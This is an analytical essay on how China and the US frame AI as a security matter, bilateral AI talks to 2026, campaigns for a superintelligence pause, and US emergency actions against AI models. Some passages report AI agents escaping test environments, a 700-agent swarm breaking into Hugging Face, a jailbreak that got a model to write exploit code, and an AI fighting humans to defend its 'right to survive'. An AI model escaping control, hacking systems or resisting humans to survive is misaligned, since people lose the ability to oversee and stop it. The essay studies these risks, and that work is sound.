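In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) used securitization theory to study how Chinese officials talk about AI. Zeng argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. China's old anxieties about its technology, the Communist Party's need to protect its rule, and tension between the great powers all encouraged this kind of talk.

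In the United States, companies often tell the government that China is a threat and ask for money or lighter rules. In Zeng's account of China, the government is the securitizing actor and companies are part of the audience. Beijing has to persuade them because private companies build most of China's leading models.

Zeng warned that this strategy could backfire. Security talk helps convince people at home, but it could also turn China inward and damage its AI industry and its ambition to lead. The study appeared before ChatGPT, so it is a better guide to why Chinese leaders want AI than to whether they fear losing control of it.

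In *ChatGPT as a security threat*, Zeng (2025) writes that ChatGPT's success alarmed Beijing because China seemed to be losing ground to the United States and because the technology seemed to threaten the Party's ideology and rule. The government responded by regulating generative AI to preserve stability at home. From August 2023, companies that offered chatbots to the public had to carry out security assessments and register their algorithms.

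Beijing burdened its own AI companies with rules at a time when it feared falling behind. This is evidence against the idea that no government will regulate its companies while a rival is ahead. But the rules mainly covered what chatbots could say to the public and did not stop anyone from training a larger model.

### What "controllable" means

Chinese leaders often say AI must be "controllable", and they use the word in more than one sense. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China needed "independent and controllable" AI hardware and software, meaning technology that foreign governments could not cut off. In the same speech he called for risk monitoring and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable".

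| Concern | What Beijing wants to protect | Usual response | Likely effect on an agreement with Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign technological pressure | National independence | Chinese chips and software | Limits on AI look like containment |
| Stability of Party rule | The Party's authority | Censorship and registration of models | Little, since Beijing can act alone |
| Loss of control | The ability to correct or stop AI systems | Testing, monitoring and emergency plans | A shared reason to cooperate |

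Two of these concerns appear together in a 2024 security standard for generative AI, which Wasil and Durgin (2024) quote at length in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. Under the standard, companies must be cautious about models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. They must also suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day. The content treated as a security risk includes incitement to subvert the state. The regulators probably cared more about speech, since they set exact thresholds for it but gave only general advice about models that copy themselves. However, it is also much easier to write precise rules for speech.

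Wasil and Durgin collected public statements on extreme AI risk from both countries. For China, they searched using the Chinese terms for "artificial general intelligence", "existential risk" and "alignment", and prioritized officials and senior academics who advise them. Experts in both countries worried about intelligence explosions and about systems that escape human control. Computer scientists at Peking University, for example, wrote that an intelligence explosion would by default end in catastrophe.

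The warning most relevant to the sovereignty framing came from Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's internet censorship system. In 2020 he wrote that AI that came to defend its own "right to survive" could fight human beings. Fang belongs to China's security establishment, so the idea had at least reached people who work to protect the state. But Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged such dangers, so their collection can't show how common the worry is. They describe the Chinese scholars who fear existential risk as an influential minority.

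Loss of control has since become more prominent in official documents. In September 2025 Chinese regulators revised their AI Safety Governance Framework and added the prevention of loss of control to its principles. In October 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control. He proposed that they discuss global rules to "safeguard common security", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). His remarks come close to a claim about humanity's security, but in Xinhua's account he did not describe a catastrophe or ask anyone to slow down. Guo and Zhang's finding that Chinese policy texts link "safety" most closely with "stability" is another reason to interpret them cautiously.

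The Party has a strong reason to accept the sovereignty framing, because it tolerates no rival centre of power and could not command a superintelligence that escaped control. But it also has a strong reason to keep developing AI. Zeng (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and China's Authoritarian Governance*, describes the government's AI plan as a gamble that AI will bring a booming economy, a smooth social transition and proof that the Party's values are superior. A pause would put some of those benefits at risk. Chinese leaders who feared losing control might therefore respond as some American officials would, by taking over the laboratories and continuing to develop AI.

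### How China received earlier warnings

Vuori found no Chinese arguments that nuclear weapons physically threaten humanity, although China calls for their abolition. China's conduct in the 1960s helps explain how it holds both positions. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. Beijing called the treaty a fraud that protected the monopoly of the countries that already had the bomb. China tested its own bomb in October 1964 and on the same day proposed a world summit to ban nuclear weapons. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, as one of the five states that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons.

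China told the UN Security Council in 2007 that climate change was essentially a problem of sustainable development, yet it later joined the Paris Agreement. It was quicker to accept the war on terror, because it could present its campaign against Uyghur separatists as part of a global struggle.

In these cases China accepted limits when the terms suited its position, and acknowledged a global threat when doing so was useful at home. The test ban is an awkward precedent for AI because a mutual pause now would leave American models ahead. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. Roussel and colleagues' model also predicts that the follower will be harder to persuade. Washington might have to offer something in return, such as access to chips or a share in the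 benefits of AI, but the race framing makes this very difficult for an American president.

The terrorism case suggests that Beijing could accept that AI might escape control and use the danger to justify closer supervision of its citizens and companies, without slowing AI development at all.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Some Chinese companies clearly want to build AGI. Alibaba has published its roadmap, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that AGI is his company's goal. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models. Lim and Kok report that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. Even if the accusation is true, knowing about the copying is different from directing it, and copying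 mostly helps a company stay close behind the leader.

The government's own conduct looks less like a race to superintelligence, and the best evidence concerns chips. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under American licences. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If Chinese leaders expected superintelligence within a few years and thought it would decide the contest, they would presumably want every H200 they could get. Going without makes more sense if they put independence first, and it does the kind of harm to China's own industry that Zeng warned about in 2021.

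This evidence is limited, because Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips abroad until the American rule of November 2026 restricted this. A government that expected a long race might still refuse to depend on chips that Washington could withhold. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

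China's published plans mostly concern the use of AI. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets targets for the adoption of AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but no target date for superintelligence. Chinese laboratories also let anyone download many of their best models, which wins users abroad but would be an odd way to pursue a decisive military advantage. There are a few signs of secrecy. For example, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

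China seems to be racing to catch up, to spread AI through its economy and to stop depending on American technology. The evidence that its government is racing to superintelligence is weak. But a secret project could exist, and Chinese leaders may change their plans now that AI does a growing share of the research at American AI labs.

Whether Beijing is racing to build superintelligence matters more for a mutual pause than for a unilateral one. A Chinese company could build it without any government plan, so an American official can reasonably worry about pausing alone even if Beijing is not racing. A mutual pause depends on whether Beijing would agree and could make its companies comply. It probably could, and keeping a promise to pause would be easier for Beijing than checking it would be for Washington. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling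 shares two days before what would have been the largest stock-market listing in history.

### The official talks, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 the American and Chinese governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "unintended issues of control" in the most advanced AI. That month Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to hold government talks on AI risks. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

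In November 2024 Biden and Xi met again in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because neither government had said it wanted to hand that decision to AI, and it included no way to verify compliance. But it showed that the two countries could rule out one use of AI while competing over almost everything else.

Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026 by agreeing to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University that month noted that diplomats and science officials had shaped the first round, but trade negotiators were now mainly in charge because they already met regularly. It predicted that the talks would turn towards export controls and the governance of models.

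On 20 September Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Fudan's prediction was therefore at least premature.

Xi visited Washington a few days later. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that he urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs. By the Chinese account, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI (Stan, 2026, *'Always under human control'*). The two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments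 confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The White House added that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Chinese officials kept using the term "AI", at least in the English reports of their state media. Even if both governments adopted Trump's preferred name, that would not mean they feared the same thing.

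The United States and China disagreed openly about who should make the rules for AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, though China was willing to keep talking to the United States (Global Times, 2026, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*). China has good reason to prefer the UN, where it can expect support from developing countries. In July it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the global South.

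On 10 November, Bessent set a more ambitious agenda for the dialogue, saying it would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). These topics are much closer to the concerns of people who fear losing control of AI than anything in the trade talks was.

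Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, and Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI.

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | What they refused or left out |
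|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2023 | To hold talks on AI risks | Any limit on AI |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing beyond an exchange of views | A joint statement |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Any means of checking |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A dialogue between governments | Its format and membership |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Trump resisted curbs on AI |
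| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions, by Bessent's account | Trump rejected global regulation |

None of these agreements limits how powerful an AI system either country may build. In the autumn of 2026 the American president publicly refused restraint, while the Chinese president asked for more cooperation. This weakens the claim that Beijing would never agree to slow down, because Washington has not made a serious offer. But in the public accounts of these meetings, Xi did not propose a pause either, and general talk of safety makes China look responsible without holding back its companies.

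### What an incident channel could do

If a swarm like the 700 OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July entered a Chinese bank, Beijing might mistake it for an American attack. A quick warning from Washington that a company had lost control of its agents could prevent retaliation. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that a mechanism for such warnings requires both countries to accept that they are vulnerable, but not to trust each other. Accepting this would be a modest step towards the sovereignty framing, since each government would be admitting that AI can act against its wishes.

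It is less certain whether the channel will work. The White House did not define what counts as an incident. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, points out that the arrangement leaves out private companies, even though they would often be the first to know that something had gone wrong.

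Earlier direct lines between the two countries also failed when they were needed. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from Washington after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military planned to intercept the ship. The report was false and had been produced using AI, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article that relies on unnamed sources. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated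 information* repeats a description of the report as having "almost started a war" with China. That may be too strong, because the military did not intercept the ship and nobody can know how Beijing would have responded if it had.

In this case, people trusted a false report and began to act on it, but no AI system escaped control. Pressure to race could make such mistakes more likely if it leads armed forces to adopt AI before they know when to distrust it.

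The Shenzhen understanding might not have prevented the scare, because the officers who planned to intercept the Chinese ship were already complying with both versions of the rule that Bessent gave. He first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the rule will work.

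## Efforts to bring security officials into a coalition for restraint

By late 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government had agreed to limit how powerful an AI system its companies could build, although scientists had warned both for years. Some campaigners therefore take the sovereignty framing to legislators and security professionals.

### Why security officials might join

Security officials are used to preparing for things that may never happen. In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day exercise in Ottawa. The roughly 30 participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. As Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe in *AI National Security Scenarios*, participants set aside the question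 of which future was most likely and asked what would follow from each. This approach lets planners act before anyone settles the argument about probabilities. Cass-Beggs and da Mota accept that it is reasonable to doubt that superintelligence will arrive within five years, but they think a government would be imprudent to remain unprepared.

The same habit can also help the case for racing China, since an official who prepares for an unlikely loss of control over AI will probably prepare for an unlikely Chinese breakthrough too. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who surveyed national-security professionals in 2026, cite the strategist Andy Marshall's view that the most dangerous error is to misjudge whether your own institution can adapt to a shift already under way. Military leaders could take this view as a reason either to restrain AI or to buy more of it.

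Officials also have authority that scientists lack. Opponents of a pause can call a computer scientist naive about China more easily than they can an admiral. Richard Nixon had built his career on anti-communism, which similarly helped protect him from the charge of weakness when he renounced biological weapons and visited Beijing.

People with security backgrounds don't always favour restraint. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from the Office of Rep. Min, describes a meeting of legislators where Eli Crane, a Republican congressman and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned at the same meeting that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress failed to act on national security concerns.

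The remaining reason is self-interest. The race framing appeals to officials partly because it lets them imagine commanding the most powerful system in the world, and they would command nothing if the system escaped control. The Ottawa exercise shows how far this argument reaches. Participants considered five futures for 2030:

1. AI progress stalls.
2. Advanced AI stays mostly under its users' control but leaves society vulnerable.
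3. Two or more superintelligences exist, and people can control them.
4. One superintelligence exists, and its owner can control it.
5. One or more superintelligences escape control.

The fifth future is the only one in which a machine takes power from every government. The main danger in the third is a very fast war, and in the fourth it is global tyranny. An American official who expected the United States to own the single controllable system might find the fourth future attractive. The sovereignty framing therefore depends on persuading officials that controlling the system is the hard part.

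### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI had no parliamentary contacts when it began approaching British legislators in December 2024. By 5 May 2026, 125 legislators had signed its statement, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to lgonza's post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. About three staff had worked on the campaign and held more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians they met who did not already support the campaign, roughly half went on to sign. The post is not independent, because its authors belong, as they disclose, to a community that some ControlAI staff helped to found.

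The post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks its recruitment among the fastest, which seems fair. But its estimate that about 8.9% of all parliamentarians have signed looks too high. It implies a total of roughly 1,400 parliamentarians, which is about the number at Westminster alone, while the 125 signatories include people from the devolved legislatures. The share at Westminster is closer to 6.6%.

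The signatories agreed that superintelligent systems would "compromise national and global security" and asked for binding regulation of the most powerful AI rather than a ban. The statement also begins with the risk of extinction, so nobody can tell whether the sovereignty framing or the humanity framing persuaded them. ControlAI could find out fairly easily by offering each legislator, at random, a version that uses only one of the framings. The published count also does not show how many signatories have worked in defence or intelligence.

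Fewer British legislators have publicly supported a ban on superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that this was not the right approach.

Access to ministers may be part of the explanation. lgonza counts at least 530 documented ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is uneven because ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers and peers, but ministers are the enabling audience here, and they heard far more from the industry and its supporters than from ControlAI.

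In March 2026 Sobel and other MPs had also tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, drafted with ControlAI's input. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, for example if they were likely to cause serious damage to national security. The minister would also have to report on what could cause such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence. The Commons had not considered the amendment by May. The amendment would prepare the government for an emergency, but companies could keep building more capable systems until one arose. The shutdown power would also be useful only while somebody could still physically shut the systems down.

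The American campaign is at an earlier stage. ControlAI counts more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff, and over 195,000 messages from citizens to elected officials. lgonza reports that 18 members of Congress had attended briefings in person by the spring of 2026. Andrea (2026) reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that the organisation had briefed 279 lawmakers across all the countries where it works by March 2026. These numbers measure access and effort, and a legislator who attends a briefing may still do nothing. Still, legislators in both countries had bills to ban superintelligence before them by September. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, connects the bills with growing fear that AI systems could escape human control.

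### The superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. *AI Safety Briefing* reports more than 136,000 signatures, but it is a lobbying handout and therefore a weak source.

For a coalition with security officials, two of the signatories matter more than the total number. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral, chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice was President Obama's national security adviser. Both had left those posts by the time they signed. Serving officials can seldom sign a public demand that their government rejects, so the shortage of their signatures does not show that they disagree, and petitions are a poor way to find out what they think.

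### Countries other than the United States and China

Canadian legislators from several parties have gone further than ControlAI's British signatories. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* records that they want their government to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence, and to make protection from superintelligence a national security priority. Security officials will recognise "trust but verify" as Ronald Reagan's motto in arms control talks with Moscow.

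The sovereignty framing should appeal more to Canadian officials than to American ones. Canada has no lead over China to protect, and if an American or Chinese company built a superintelligence, the Canadian government would probably have no say in how it behaved. But Canada depends on the United States for much of its defence, so its officials may hesitate to campaign against an American programme.

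The main recommendation from the Ottawa exercise was that governments should start preparing now. One further recommendation raised by participants was to remove regulatory obstacles to the adoption of reliable AI. Another was to prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable, which amounts to a worldwide pause. But Cass-Beggs and da Mota report no vote, and because of the event's confidentiality rule, readers cannot know whether an intelligence officer or an AI researcher proposed the pause. The organisers also chose the five scenarios, so it is no surprise that people discussed an uncontrollable superintelligence.

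If the United States and China will not cooperate yet, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want other governments to prepare agreements that the two could join later. They could, for instance, agree on how to define a forbidden system and test ways of inspecting data centres. This would save time if an accident suddenly made Washington and Beijing willing to negotiate. Until then, it would not restrain the two countries where most of the leading laboratories are based.

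At the United Nations in September 2026, several other leaders called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed their calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the urgency required practical solutions. The British government rejected a ban in its answer to Sobel's supporters, even though Britain lacks a superpower's reasons to race.

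| Who | What they supported | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| More than 136,000 signatories, including Mullen and Rice | A prohibition on superintelligence until two conditions are met | Ban |
| More than 70 British MPs and peers | Sobel's proposed prohibition | Ban |
| Canadian MPs and senators from several parties | A verified international prohibition | Ban |
| 125 British legislators | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | Oversight |
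| 11 MPs who co-sponsored the amendment | Power to shut down AI in an emergency | Preparedness |
| About 30 participants in Ottawa | No vote; the main recommendation was to prepare | Preparedness |

The numbers cannot be added together because some people appear more than once. John McDonnell and Desmond Swayne, for example, signed ControlAI's statement and co-sponsored the amendment. Most of the people in the table are legislators or private citizens, so the coalition has politicians who use the language of security but few members from the security services.

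### The order against two Anthropic models

Security institutions have also limited AI on their own initiative. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

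Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. The government had not ordered a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around the model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used it to make Fable 5 find software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could do the same. Most of what is publicly known about the dispute comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the danger look small.

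The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the order after an evaluation of "diversion risks", the export-control term for the danger that a product will reach the wrong people. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that OpenAI was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

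An administration that disliked regulation stopped an American company, Anthropic, from selling its best product, with immediate effect. It acted because foreigners might misuse the model, which has little to do with the risk of a system acting against everyone's wishes. The order restricted who could use two finished models but did not forbid Anthropic to train a better one. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Even then, laboratories could have kept developing more capable systems for their own use.

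### The pause in codebreaking research

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, came closer to pausing research itself. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

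*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, says that all three companies had paused this research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet and had restricted access to the findings. They did not announce a pause in the statement, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

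The NSA was also considering lasting rules. People in the industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and the agency might see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

| | Order of June 2026 | Codebreaking pause |
|---|---|---|
| What it limited | Foreign nationals' use of two finished models; in practice, everyone's | AI research into weaknesses in encryption |
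| Reported reason | A way around the safeguards | Fear that others could break encryption, partly by stealing the work |
| Form | Binding export control | A request, with rules under discussion |
| Duration | 18 days | From October or November, depending on the company; still in force in early December |
| Effect on training more capable models | None reported | None reported |

The NSA asked for a unilateral codebreaking pause despite the usual argument against pausing AI, that foreign competitors would continue. Opponents of the codebreaking pause made the same argument. One of Reuters' sources noted that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, while by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind. The security expert Christopher Soghoian said that foreign companies would freely do the research that Americans could not, and that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math".

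I think this is the most encouraging precedent for advocates of restraint, because officials accepted that an American discovery could endanger the United States. Advocates who use the sovereignty framing want officials to apply the same reasoning to superintelligence. But the danger officials saw was a hostile state with a stolen weapon, which fitted the NSA's existing work and concerned one narrow field. An official could support that pause and still want American laboratories to build superintelligence as fast as possible, perhaps with tighter security.

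### Secrecy, military use and state control

The codebreaking pause also illustrates the main objection to working with security officials, which is that they may restrain a technology in public while keeping it for themselves. An agency whose job is to break codes has asked others to stop looking for ways to break them, and wants to see the results first. It may be trying to protect the country. But a laboratory that paused superintelligence research on similar terms might hand its work to a secret state programme, which would leave the world no safer from an uncontrollable system.

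VandeHei reports that the NSA already examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and thinks it almost certainly helps explain why Trump chose the director of national intelligence to lead his new AI task force. He considers the handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive.

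There is a good case for some of this secrecy, because publishing a way to break encryption before banks and hospitals have replaced it would mostly help criminals. VandeHei also thinks no other federal agency can match the NSA's technical staff. The secrecy was partly temporary, since the NSA warned the public in early December to move to new forms of encryption.

Secrecy is much less useful for a mutual pause, because China can't be reassured by restraint it cannot see. If China learned that the NSA was secretly reviewing every new American model, it might reasonably suspect a military programme. A coalition that wants China to slow down therefore has to ask for inspections and published limits, which intelligence agencies tend to dislike.

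Security rules could also drive away the scientists in the coalition. Geo News reports frustration among AI researchers and cryptographers at the pause, and some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Many of the people who warn about superintelligence are not American or work with people who are not.

### When defence programmes absorb safety

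A second objection is that officials will adopt the language of safety and use it to justify buying more AI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend making AI more reliable and controllable, partly because businesses and consumers would then be more willing to adopt it. They compare AI with nuclear power, which many Americans rejected after the accident at Three Mile Island. An army has the same reason to want dependable systems, and it will probably use more AI once it has them.

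In August 2026, after AI agents had escaped from test environments, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures while the companies pitched ideas to keep their federal contracts. Lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". A safety programme that helps companies keep their contracts is unlikely to lead them to build less.

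The reply is that such work can still reduce the danger, because engineers who learn to stop a military agent from exceeding its orders may learn something about controlling stronger systems. Campaigners don't have to oppose that research, but they should not count it as a step towards a pause. A useful test is whether anyone in the programme has the authority to stop a training run and would ever be expected to use it.

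### Emergency powers and democratic control

The June order took effect at once and gave no detailed reasons. Anthropic complied but objected to the process. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and that this order did not meet that standard. Anthropic has a commercial interest in predictable rules, but an official who can withdraw a product without explanation could also use that power to punish a company for offending the president. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce", which suggests a negotiation more than a settled rule.

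Supporters of emergency powers can answer that an AI system might spread faster than a legislature can meet. That is a good argument for writing the rules in advance. The British amendment would do this by having Parliament define the emergency and require a report on its causes. But its definition is rather wide, covering large disruption to infrastructure and serious damage to national security from any cause connected with AI. A minister might stretch it to deal with a protest movement that used AI to organise, for instance, unless courts or Parliament could quickly review the decision.

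The Ottawa participants raised the wider danger that one person, faction or country could take control of advanced AI for its own advantage. They wanted checks inside companies, within states and between them. A coalition that let security officials make every decision would remove some of those checks in order to protect the country from AI.

### When is securitization justified?

Floyd has asked when securitization is morally right, as well as when it succeeds. In *The Morality of Security* (2019) she adapts the idea of a just war. The threat must be real and existential, and what it endangers must be worth protecting. Those who respond must sincerely intend to protect it. They must expect to do more good than harm, and have a better chance of success than ordinary politics would offer. Their measures must target the threat, cause as little harm as possible, respect certain human rights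 and end once the threat has passed.

The June order does badly on this test if Anthropic's account is accurate. By that account, the trick exposed flaws that weaker models could also find, so it hardly threatened anyone's survival. The order cut off hundreds of millions of people, though it ended quickly. The codebreaking pause has a stronger cause, because so much of the economy depends on encryption, and it harms far fewer people. Soghoian's objection concerns its chance of success. If foreign researchers will soon find the same weaknesses, a pause would gain little time, although a few months might matter a great deal to a bank replacing its systems. The proposed rules are harder to defend than the pause because a clearance requirement could outlast the emergency.

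The threat that would justify a pause on superintelligence is the gravest possible, but also the least certain. Floyd requires an actual threat, not just a sincere belief in one, and nobody can yet prove that a superintelligence would escape control. Governments would have to act on a probability, as they do when they prepare for war. Floyd's requirement about success favours a mutual, verified pause over a unilateral one, because China could wait out a unilateral pause.

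Floyd's theory also raises a problem for the sovereignty framing. In her view, a state deserves protection because of what it does for people, such as meeting their basic needs. A threat to the power of generals or party leaders is therefore not enough to justify emergency measures, though it may be what persuades them. Officials who joined the coalition only to keep their power might support a pause until they thought they could control the system, and then resume work in secret. The superintelligence statement offers some protection against this, because its signatories want the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that development is safe and the public supports it. Security officials could enforce that condition but would not decide when it had been met.
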